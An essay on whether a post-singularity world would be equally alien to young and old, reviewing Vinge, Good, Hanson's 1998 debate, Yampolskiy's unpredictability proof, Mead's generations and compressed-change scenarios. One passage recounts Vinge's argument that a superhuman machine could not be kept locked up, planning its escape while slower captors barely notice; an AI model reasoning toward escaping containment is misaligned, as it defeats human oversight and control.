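# Whether the world after a technological singularity would be equally alien to every generation

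## What the claim says, and four things "alien" can mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which minds smarter than humans take over driving progress. Those minds might be artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or people whose abilities technology has raised. Most writing on the subject is about whether such a transition will happen and whether humanity would survive it, but some writers make a narrower claim about the people who live through it. They think the world after a singularity would be alien to everyone who grew up before it, and about as alien to the young as to the old. A seventeen-year-old grew up with different machines than a seventy-year-old and expects different things of life, so we would normally expect the younger person to cope better with whatever comes next. These writers think a singularity would remove that advantage.

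The claim has three parts: that a singularity will happen, that the world after it will be alien, and that it will be alien to all generations to about the same degree. Each part could be wrong separately. A reader can doubt that a singularity will happen and still ask what would follow from one, or expect a very strange world but think the old would be far more lost in it than the young. "About the same degree" allows for some gap between old and young, as long as it is small compared with how much both would have to adapt.

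### Four senses of "alien"

The trouble starts with the word "alien", which covers at least four different conditions.

- *Unpredictable*: people today cannot say what the later world will contain. The score of next Saturday's football match is unpredictable, though nobody has any difficulty understanding it on Saturday evening.
- *Unintelligible*: people today could not understand the later world even if someone explained it to them. A dog that lives with an accountant is in this position with regard to tax.
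- *Unfamiliar*: people's skills, habits and expectations would no longer fit the later world. Visitors to a foreign country meet this when they cannot read the signs or work the ticket machine.
- *Unwelcome*: the later world would lack what people today value. A town that replaces its library with a car park becomes a little more alien, in this sense, to the people who used to read there.

Any one of these can occur without the other three. The foreign country is unfamiliar, but a guidebook can describe it in advance, a local can explain the ticket machine, and people pay to go there. The dog knows to the minute when the accountant will sit down at the desk, is at home in the house and has everything it wants, but it will never understand tax. The council announced the car park a year ahead, and every driver knows how to use one.

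The distinction between senses of "alien" matters most for the part of the claim about generations, because equality between old and young is easy to establish in some senses and hard in others. If nobody can predict the later world, grandparent and grandchild are equally unable to predict it. If the world is unintelligible because the human mind is too small to understand it, a few decades of age will make little difference.

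If "alien" means unfamiliar, anyone who thinks the young would be as badly placed as the old has to explain why their more recent habits would not help, since skills and habits differ with age. If it means unwelcome, a change that takes away what the old care about might leave the young content, because generations do not all value the same things. So even if everyone is equally unable to foresee the world after a singularity, it does not follow that everyone would be equally unable to live in it.

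### Where the word comes from

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. These words are Ulam's summary, though later writers often attribute them to von Neumann. In the sentence just before, Ulam does quote von Neumann, who worried that people might stop valuing abstract science: "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The passage doesn't mention a machine smarter than a person, but it already contains two of the four senses of "alien", a way of life that no longer works and a set of interests that dies out.

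The idea of the machine came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he pointed out that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one. He expected an "explosion" at that point, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He put the idea in the form usually cited now in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called what would follow an intelligence explosion.

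In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains how machines could repeatedly design more intelligent successors. If humans design a machine more intelligent than they are, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. Since humans designed the first machine, its successor will be more intelligent than it is. That successor can then do the same, and so on, provided that each machine does what it is capable of. The argument doesn't specify the size of the improvements, so they could keep getting smaller and might leave the world looking much as it did.

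According to Chalmers, the novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for this cluster of ideas in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) spread the term and tied it firmly to superhuman intelligence, which he called "the essence of the Singularity". He thought von Neumann had had only ordinary progress in mind, and that ordinary progress would bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they try things out in their heads rather than in the world. He argued that a mind able to run such trials much faster still would open a regime as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

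All four senses of "alien" appear in Vinge's essay, and he does not separate them. He says that science-fiction writers faced an "opaque wall" when they tried to imagine the future, which makes it unpredictable. His comparison with animals suggests that it would also be unintelligible. He says that old models would have to be discarded, which makes it unfamiliar, and he includes human extinction among the possible outcomes, which would make it unwelcome. A reader persuaded by one of these points can easily come to believe the other three.

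The word "singularity" also suggests that something becomes infinite, and in one version of the idea, described by Chalmers, something does. Suppose that machines of human-level intelligence take two years to design processors twice as fast, and then run on the new processors. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series is over in four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, although they may still allow speeds and intelligences far beyond the human. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said that he had borrowed the word from mathematics for a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there need become infinite. Hardly anyone believes in the infinite version, so the impossibility of infinite growth is not a good reason to dismiss the singularity.

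### Which kind of singularity the claim requires

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" to mean several things, and a small literature tried to distinguish them. In *Singularity and Predictability*, a comment on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) identified three meanings. *Verticality* is a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman AI. *Unpredictability* is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the other two did. He pointed out that the third is a much stronger claim than that we know little about the later world now, because it means that such knowledge is impossible to get.

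The claim about generations plainly requires superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three features, because superintelligence distinguishes a singularity from a century of ordinary rapid change. It also requires modest verticality. If the change took three hundred years, nobody who grew up before it would live to see the world after it. Each generation would experience only part of the change, as generations always have. Unpredictability is necessary only if "alien" means "unpredictable", since a person could foresee the later world in some detail and still have no idea how to live in it.

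The writer Damien Broderick reports that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, distinguished three varieties of singularity. In the *Transcension*, people augment themselves or move their minds onto computers and become something more than human, completely different and unknowable. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow down. The *Wall*, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens, because it has become too weird.

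If anything, the Inflexion Point counts against the claim, because people have time to get used to a world in which change is slowing down. The Wall conflates failing to predict something with failing to understand it, which are two different senses of "alien". The Transcension would give the claim its most extreme form, and Sandberg thought it the most dangerous of the three ideas. It is so overwhelming that discussion tends to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world beyond.

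Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings in the literature and grouped the main ones into a different set of three: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had already made a similar division in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

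The core claim of the *Accelerating Change* school is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so we can predict roughly when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the *Event Horizon* school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is then absolutely unpredictable, because only someone as smart as those minds could know what they would do. The core claim of the *Intelligence Explosion* school is Good's feedback loop, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

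Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, nobody can consistently predict the technology of 2099 by extending a curve and also hold that everything past the first superhuman mind is unknowable. The claim about generations requires only core claims, taking its strangeness from the Event Horizon school and its speed from the idea of an intelligence explosion. It does not require absolute unpredictability, which is hard to defend. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461, describes the outcome as "alien and unpredictable" but adds that if we knew what a superintelligence wanted, we could predict that it would probably get it, even if we had no idea how.

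### Which generations the claim covers

A generation, or birth cohort, is a group of people born in the same period who were young under the same conditions. The claim concerns generations whose formative years, roughly the teens and early twenties, fall before the singularity. On a common view, many habits and attitudes settle during those years.

In *Singularity*, an email he wrote at eighteen, Yudkowsky (1997) described himself as part of the first generation to grow up with computers. He had encountered his first Macintosh at about seven, and said that he had grown up "in two realities". He had known since childhood what his elders had to learn as adults. According to the claim, nobody alive before a singularity would have that kind of head start on the world after it.

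People born after the singularity would have no earlier habits to unlearn, so the new world need not be unfamiliar to them, and they might not miss what their grandparents miss. It could still be unintelligible to them. A child might be comfortable in a world run by superintelligences but understand very little of what happens there, just as a dog can be comfortable in an accountant's house without understanding the accountant's work.

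In his 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff, a transition that might last less than a hundred hours, with a soft takeoff that takes years. People would be almost exactly the same age before and after a hard takeoff. But a child who was eight at the start of a ten-year soft takeoff would be eighteen at the end, and would have spent much of the formative period living through the change. The claim is therefore stronger for a hard takeoff.

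It also assumes that people stay more or less as they are. Vinge thought some might not, and that a mind that kept growing would eventually look back and wonder what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self. Someone like that would find the past alien rather than the new world.

The question is more urgent now than it was in 1965, though forecasts in this field have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, no AI system meets Good's definition, since none far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. But AI systems now help design their successors, which is the activity Good's argument depends on, and the period Vinge gave ends in four years. If he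 is right, the person who is seventeen today will be at most about twenty-one when it happens, and the person who is seventy has a fair chance of still being alive.

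## The view that nobody alive today can see past the singularity

Vinge's 1993 essay is the classic statement of this view, and it starts from a problem faced by writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. Vinge explained that these writers could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something they could not describe, and in the near future. A galactic empire had once seemed like something only posthuman beings could run. By 1993 even an empire of a few planets seemed that way, presumably because smarter minds would arrive before the spaceships did.

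Vinge had run into this "opaque wall" early in his career. Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* describes Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), which imagines a brain connected directly to a computer's data. The obvious sequel was about the first human with such a connection. Vinge later recalled that he tried to write something like this, and that the editor John Campbell returned it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

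This is good evidence that such stories are hard to write. An author can call a character a genius, but can give that character only the plans and remarks the author is able to think of. A visitor to the later world would have an easier job than the novelist, because the visitor could observe that world instead of inventing it. So the wall supports the claim that the later world is unpredictable, but not the claim that it is unintelligible. Vinge based his argument for the second claim on the difference between a fast mind and a better one.

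### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge drew that distinction while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you do, you could spend ten years planning your escape while only about five minutes passed for them. Vinge called a mind like this, human in kind but run at high speed, *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would differ in kind, and he used the example of a dog to argue that speed alone would not produce one. A dog's mind running at a million times its normal speed would get through a thousand years of dog life in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to any human insight.

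A world run by weakly superhuman minds would contain roughly what humans might have produced with many more centuries. Nobody today could say what that is, but its makers would think as people do, and a patient one could explain it to us. Only strong superhumanity threatens to make the later world unintelligible. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, and he thought the best guesses would come from considering the strong kind. In a 1998 mailing list message, he classed as weak the human minds that are copied onto computers and sped up, because the people "would not become much greater within themselves".

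Although Vinge argued that people today cannot see past the singularity, he described in some detail what strong superhumanity might involve. He expected minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. He thought the new era would be too different for our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging individuals who can share only a little through channels such as speech. Yet he also thought that some notions of ethics would still apply, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost.

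In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge nevertheless said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket to any date, Vinge chose fifty years ahead, by which time he expected the singularity to have happened if it was going to happen at all. He remarked that the information might be profitable if he came back. He may have meant only that he would find out whether he had been right, but to bring back anything more useful, he would have had to understand some of what he saw.

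### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge's best-known argument for unintelligibility, which More quotes, compares Mark Twain with a goldfish. If Twain, who died in 1910, were brought to 1997, you could explain to him in a day or two how the world worked, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". We could understand the results of ordinary technical progress as Twain could, but a singularity would leave us as clueless as the goldfish.

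Vinge's comparison of Twain with a goldfish separates two senses of "alien", unpredictable and unintelligible. Twain could not have predicted 1997, but he could have understood it. If Vinge is right about the goldfish, we could neither predict nor understand the world after the singularity. His argument depends on whether the gap between us and a superintelligence resembles the gap between a goldfish and us.

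The economist Robin Hanson organised the most careful discussion of this question, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the argument continued for two weeks in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for human enhancement.

Hanson's own comment disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, not because it has slightly too little. Humans do have abstract thought, along with a general language in which they can explain nearly anything to one another. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and restricted ones, which cannot. On this account, humans and superintelligences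 are both general, and the goldfish is not. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think those concepts could not be explained to us. Researchers, for example, had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of taking them seriously.

A few weeks before the mailing-list debate, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quoted a sharper version of the point from Damien Sullivan, another participant. The Church–Turing thesis holds, roughly, that one general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. People who expect AI to match the human mind usually rely on this thesis, so Sullivan said it would be odd to suppose that the resulting machine does something beyond all such calculation. Hanson agreed, and thought that enough people with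 enough time could understand just about anything important. In an earlier exchange, a correspondent quoted by Yudkowsky (1996) made a similar point about hardware. The correspondent said that minds above ours might differ from us as a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes, whereas a real difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch.

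Hanson's reply is strong against the goldfish comparison but weaker against Vinge's general worry. "Given enough time and memory" is a large condition. A person can follow every step of a long calculation without knowing what it is for, just as someone can copy out a page of Hungarian without learning any. An explanation that takes longer than a human life to hear is also of no use to the person listening. Hanson did not show how much of a superintelligence's thinking could be condensed into something a human can hold in mind.

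Another of Hanson's arguments has a similar gap. When a participant compared people facing posthumans to children trying to understand adults, Hanson answered that nearly all children eventually succeed. They do, but their brains grow as they learn. A human adult who studied a superintelligence for fifteen years would still have the same sort of brain.

Even very simple creatures can get by with a limited model of more intelligent ones. Hal Finney, who took part in the September debate, pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that cockroaches thrive in human houses. Insects know nothing of our reasons, yet their behaviour suits ours in the few ways that matter to them. If Finney is right, a person might understand very little about a superintelligence but still predict correctly that it will leave certain things alone. Even a goldfish has some slight understanding,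 so Vinge's comparison is wrong to treat understanding as all or nothing.

It also ranks all minds on a single scale, with fish at the bottom, then people, then whatever comes next. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports a criticism of this ranking by the philosopher Susan Schneider. She describes "savant" systems that are far above human ability in some areas and far below it in others, and doubts that AI must progress in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level ones to superintelligence. A system that is brilliant at algebra but terrible at running a shop does not surpass us in the way we surpass a goldfish. But this criticism applies more to the path towards superintelligence than to superintelligence itself, which in the full sense would have no such weak areas.

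### What Vinge conceded

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge noted that critics usually doubted that machines could ever match the human mind. Hanson's contributors mostly accepted that machines could, but disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He fell back on a milder claim, which he still found very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and "less knowable" than past progress. He added that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

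He had also come to take a tamer picture of superhumanity more seriously. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably only a small part of it. The same might be true of a superhuman, whose conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's, while a vast unconscious part sorted and combined information beneath it. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. We already deal with people whose hunches are better than ours and who cannot say where those hunches come from.

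Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to bother analysing the world after a singularity. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. By 7 September Hanson was mostly convinced that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word."

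Vinge continued to favor this view. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity." In a 2008 conversation, later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban 2024), he said he was more convinced than most people that we cannot see beyond the event, and he repeated his goldfish comparison. The milder version of the claim is the defensible one. When pressed, Vinge defended his stronger statements only as an intuition.

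### Whether anyone could predict a smarter mind

A separate argument for the horizon is that we could not predict smarter minds, whether or not we could understand them. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by copying its moves. You can't play that well, so you don't know exactly where it will move. The argument applies only where people can't play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best moves, so a superintelligence could play no better than a person who had learned them.

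The same example shows how much prediction is left over. Chess federations rate players with a system that Arpad Elo devised, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected score:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Against an opponent rated 400 points lower, D is 400, so 10^(−D/400) is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over ten games the stronger player should score about nine points. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score per game is about 0.99. Someone who barely knows how the pieces move can do this calculation. As the gap widens, the forecast becomes more certain, but that person gets no better at predicting the stronger player's next move.

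Someone can predict how a game will end without being able to predict the moves that lead there, as another example from Arbital shows. Suppose there are twenty legal moves and an onlooker, having no idea which the champion will choose, gives each a one in twenty chance. If the champion were replaced by a machine that picks moves at random, the onlooker's forecast of the next move would be the same, but the onlooker should expect the machine to lose quickly. The onlooker knows that the champion chooses moves in order to win and is good at it, and can know this without knowing the moves.

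So someone who cannot predict actions may still be able to predict their results. In his comment for Hanson's collection, Bostrom named several features of the later world that he thought were foreseeable. But chess results are easier to predict, because the rules are fixed, everyone knows what counts as winning, and a rating summarises many past games. The first superintelligence would have no track record, and people might not know what it was trying to achieve. Knowing who will win a chess game also doesn't tell an onlooker which pieces will still be on the board, and people who have to live in the later world are more like the pieces than the onlooker.

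Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the chess argument into a formal proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability "to precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
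2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Because the claim is about predicting "precisely and consistently", the proof shows at most that no one can predict every decision. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's move, for example when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance, and he suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted. By that rule, prediction gets gradually harder rather than becoming impossible at a certain point. He also cites a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld about cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of them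 there is no short cut to working out the exact state of the grid, but a coarser description of it is predictable.

A reader commenting on Arbital's page raised a further weakness in the second step. Someone could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact move. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position every second without stopping would need more than six years to match one second of the machine's work, and more than a thousand years for a move that took it three minutes. The argument therefore holds if "predict" means "predict in time". But then the person fails to predict the move only because they are too slow, and speed is also all that separates us from a weakly superhuman mind. The chess argument therefore supports the claim that the later world is unpredictable, but not the goldfish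 comparison.

Yampolskiy himself distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility, and today's AI systems help show that people can understand something they could not have predicted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people already cannot predict the specific actions of systems that surpass them in a field, and concludes that we are "not completely helpless" about smarter beings, since we may know what they would do without knowing how. Sometimes the "how" also becomes clear afterwards. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a famous conjecture about such sets, had not foreseen the argument, but he could follow it well enough to judge it worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of the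 most elegant proofs.

People who can check a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro are in the position of Mark Twain, who could have understood today's world if someone had explained it to him, rather than that of a goldfish, which could not. Their ability to check it is only modest evidence about whether people could understand strongly superhuman minds, because GPT-5.4 Pro is not one and a proof is about the easiest thing for an outsider to check. A business plan or a constitution would be a harder test.

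### A horizon that was always there

Long before Vinge, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, with or without a singularity. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, since if we could anticipate tomorrow's discoveries today we would already have made them. He concluded that we cannot predict the future course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper did not think this ruled out every social prediction, since an economist may still say what will happen if certain conditions hold.

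Popper's argument applies to 1957 as much as to a singularity. He held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, so a superintelligence would have a horizon too, even if it were far beyond ours. On its own, the argument doesn't show that the transition Vinge had in mind is special. But a singularity would change how much of the future depends on new knowledge, and how soon. In a quiet century, things people already know, such as the harvest calendar and the law of inheritance, settle most of what happens next year. If superhuman minds made discoveries at great speed and these quickly reshaped everything else, much less of the future would fall under Popper's exception for developments that don't depend on new knowledge.

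In his message of 7 September, Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the same thing within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson saw little support for that timing, because growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in how fast brains work, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in growth. The claim that the world after a singularity would be equally alien to every generation also depends on Vinge's timing.

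Vinge's defenders can say that he meant something deeper than Popper did. In a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, a contributor to the Extropians' list wrote that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Vinge, the contributor argued, was worried about a horizon beyond which people cannot even imagine the possibilities. This is a fair reading of Vinge, but it is hard to test, because nobody can name a possibility without imagining it. The contributor also gave the counterexample of Benjamin Franklin, who had already thought of preserving a body and reviving it later. People in the eighteenth century could not tell which of their ideas about the future would come true, but some of those ideas were roughly right.

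Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's thirteen commentators, thought that the singularity had already arrived for most people. Hardly anyone, he said, had tried to understand the trends transforming society, and those who had tried caught only glimpses. A future with more and smarter machines would therefore look "about equally confusing" to most people. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to an observer and moves when the observer does. Michael Lorrey, whom den Otter (1998) quoted in a reply on the list, concluded that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people would become more intelligent and see further as they approached it.

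### Whether the horizon is the same for old and young

Chislenko's remark counts against using the horizon to argue that all generations are in the same position. If the horizon depends on the observer, different people reach it at different dates. A retired bus driver who has never used a computer may reach it before a student of computer science, but a retired engineer may reach it after a student of medieval French. Age would make some difference on average, though probably less than education or curiosity.

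Vinge's view that all generations are equally unable to see past the singularity is more secure where no human can overcome the obstacle. Nobody of any age can predict the exact moves of a mind far better than any human at everything that matters. The chess argument supports this without relying on the goldfish comparison. Hanson's reply casts serious doubt on the stronger argument, that people could not understand a superhuman world. If he is right that they could with enough effort, it might take many years, which a twenty-year-old is more likely to have than a seventy-year-old.

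People themselves might also change. At a 1982 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and the change would look smooth to those who took part. Vinge recalled this in the conversation with Orban and granted that his point about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. The horizon would then separate those who had enhanced themselves from those who had not, and birth dates would matter only if they affected whether someone was enhanced.

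For people who stay as they are, the view supports only the claim that every generation would be equally unable to predict the later world. Someone who could not predict what that world would contain would still find out on waking up in it, just as an onlooker who cannot guess a champion's move sees it on the board a minute later. Being unable to predict the world beforehand also leaves open how well that person would manage there and whether they would welcome it, since two people who understood it equally little could fare very differently.

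## The view that compressed change would leave every generation equally far behind

The usual argument that the young would cope with a post-singularity world no better than the old takes "alien" to mean unfamiliar. Young people handle ordinary change better partly because they have less of it to catch up on. On this view, a singularity would add so much change so quickly that everyone would seem about equally far behind.

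### Immigrants in time

The anthropologist Margaret Mead described something similar in 1970, without any superhuman machines. She wrote in *Culture and Commitment* that "we are all immigrants in time", a line that opens *A Study of the Generation Gap*, a 1971 review in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. According to The Spectator's *Immigrants in time* (1970), "we" meant everyone who grew up before the Second World War. These people had stayed where they were while the country around them became a different one over the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. The Spectator's reviewer thought this was a much greater change than emigrating from famine Ireland to Massachusetts.

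Mead sorted cultures by who learns from whom. In a *postfigurative* culture, children learn mainly from their elders, and a boy can see his future by looking at his grandfather. In a *cofigurative* culture, people learn largely from others their own age. This often happens after a migration, when the grandfather's knowledge no longer applies but a newcomer can still copy neighbours who have settled in. In a *prefigurative* culture, which Mead thought was just beginning, adults also learn from their children. Elders had always been able to remind the young that they, too, had once been young. Now the young could reply, in a line quoted in *A Study of the Generation Gap*, "You have never been young in the world I am young in".

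Mead counted everyone who had grown up before the war as an immigrant, whatever their age. In 1970, that included both a 75-year-old born in 1895 and a 45-year-old born in 1925. The claim about a singularity only moves the dividing line from the war to the transition. Everyone who grew up before the transition becomes an immigrant, including the seventeen-year-old who today shows a grandparent how to pay for parking.

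But Mead's immigrants could ask natives for help. Immigrant parents often depend on children who learned the new language at school, and Mead wanted the old to rely on the young in much the same way. After a fast singularity, the only human natives would be babies. A seventeen-year-old and a grandparent would both be newcomers, so neither could explain the new world to the other, and they would have to ask a machine if they wanted a guide.

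Mead's book is more useful as a source of the idea than as evidence for it. The anthropologist Samuel Collins, in *Culture on the Front Lines*, finds much to admire in it, but reports that her colleagues had grown critical of her sweeping generalisations and turned away from her academic work. The Kirkus Reviews critic asked who was teaching the young if the young were to teach the old, and suggested that the word "generation" had lost its meaning and that people needed a new term for groups only five or six years apart. Many of the people Mead called immigrants lived long enough to use email, so people could evidently cross the gap she described.

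### A century in a decade

Mead's migration took about a quarter of a century. A change that left the young as badly placed as the old would have to be much larger, and fast enough for both to live through it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate compressed change, in which decades or centuries of change happen within a few years. They ask readers to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925.

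History then runs at ten times its normal speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

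If everything sped up tenfold, including people, nobody would notice. People would struggle if technology sped up while they still thought, learned and talked at the same speed as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a version in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a long waking day. People of any age would fall behind if they had to hold down a job, follow the news and learn to use a computer in that time.

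Compressing a century of change into ten years also removes one of the main ways societies adapt, which is that older people die and are replaced by people who grew up with the changes. Someone who was 20 in 1925 would have been 120 in 2025, so nobody who came of age in the world of 1925 had to live in the world of 2025. Their great-grandchildren did, and they had known nothing else. Under compression, the same person would reach the world of 2025 at 30, and a 70-year-old would reach it at 80. Both would have to make in ten years an adjustment that was actually spread over several generations.

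MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this is likely to happen, but with the next century's technology instead of the last one's. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By their estimate, AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. While AI's share is small, its growth hardly affects the total. Once it rivals the human share, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI labour. They expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving quickly and drug development more slowly, because its experiments take time. The parts of life that change later would stay familiar for longer, so old habits would keep working there.

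Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the same factor of ten in a lecture at Oxford. He said that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, everything that used to take ten years might take one (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). He gives no calculation for the figure, so it adds little to the earlier argument except the opinion of someone close to the work.

### Larger compressions

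Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and AI forecaster, imagines a typical person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the five centuries feel like five years. He chose that factor because he expects vast numbers of superhuman AI systems that think and act at least a hundred times faster than people.

In the first of the five years, Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February and the Spanish Armada sails in September, but in December people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. The fourth year covers 1820 to 1920. Railways appear in January, the telegraph in March and the telephone in July. The Wright brothers fly in November, and a month later the First World War kills several of the person's friends.

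Kokotajlo's picture conveys very well what it would be like never to have time to settle into anything. But because it starts in 1520, it makes equality between generations look easier than it would be now. A man of 70 in 1520 and his grandson of 20 had learned to live in much the same England. They would be about equally bewildered by 2020, largely because they were so alike to begin with, and today's grandparents and grandchildren are less alike. The story also shows that the amount of change in a century varies, since daily life changed far less in the century after 1520 than in the century after 1820.

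Blogger Steve Newman doubts that AI will transform the world in the next few years but argues that it may well do so within fifty years. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, published in Second Thoughts, he predicts an "Unrecognizable Age" once AI becomes more adaptable than people. He expects it in the coming decades partly because world economic growth has sped up over the past two thousand years, though a reader pointed out that growth has looked steadily exponential since 1950.

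Newman's point about adaptability gives the claim about generations some support that does not depend on the amount of change. In the past, when a machine took over one kind of job, people moved to another that no machine could do. If AI can learn the next job sooner than the displaced worker can, the worker has no job to move to. A young worker can usually retrain faster than someone of sixty, but that advantage helps little if both are competing with a machine that retrains faster than either.

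Newman then tells a story to show how AI might get round the laws, permits and politics that slow things down on Earth. In 2055, ten thousand robots land on Ceres, an asteroid 587 miles wide, and every year they build enough equipment to double their number. After ten doublings, there are about 10 million robots in 2065. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, so twenty more doublings bring the total to about ten trillion by 2075. The robots also build data centres that house ten trillion digital minds working on science and technology, which Newman puts at roughly a million times the human research effort.

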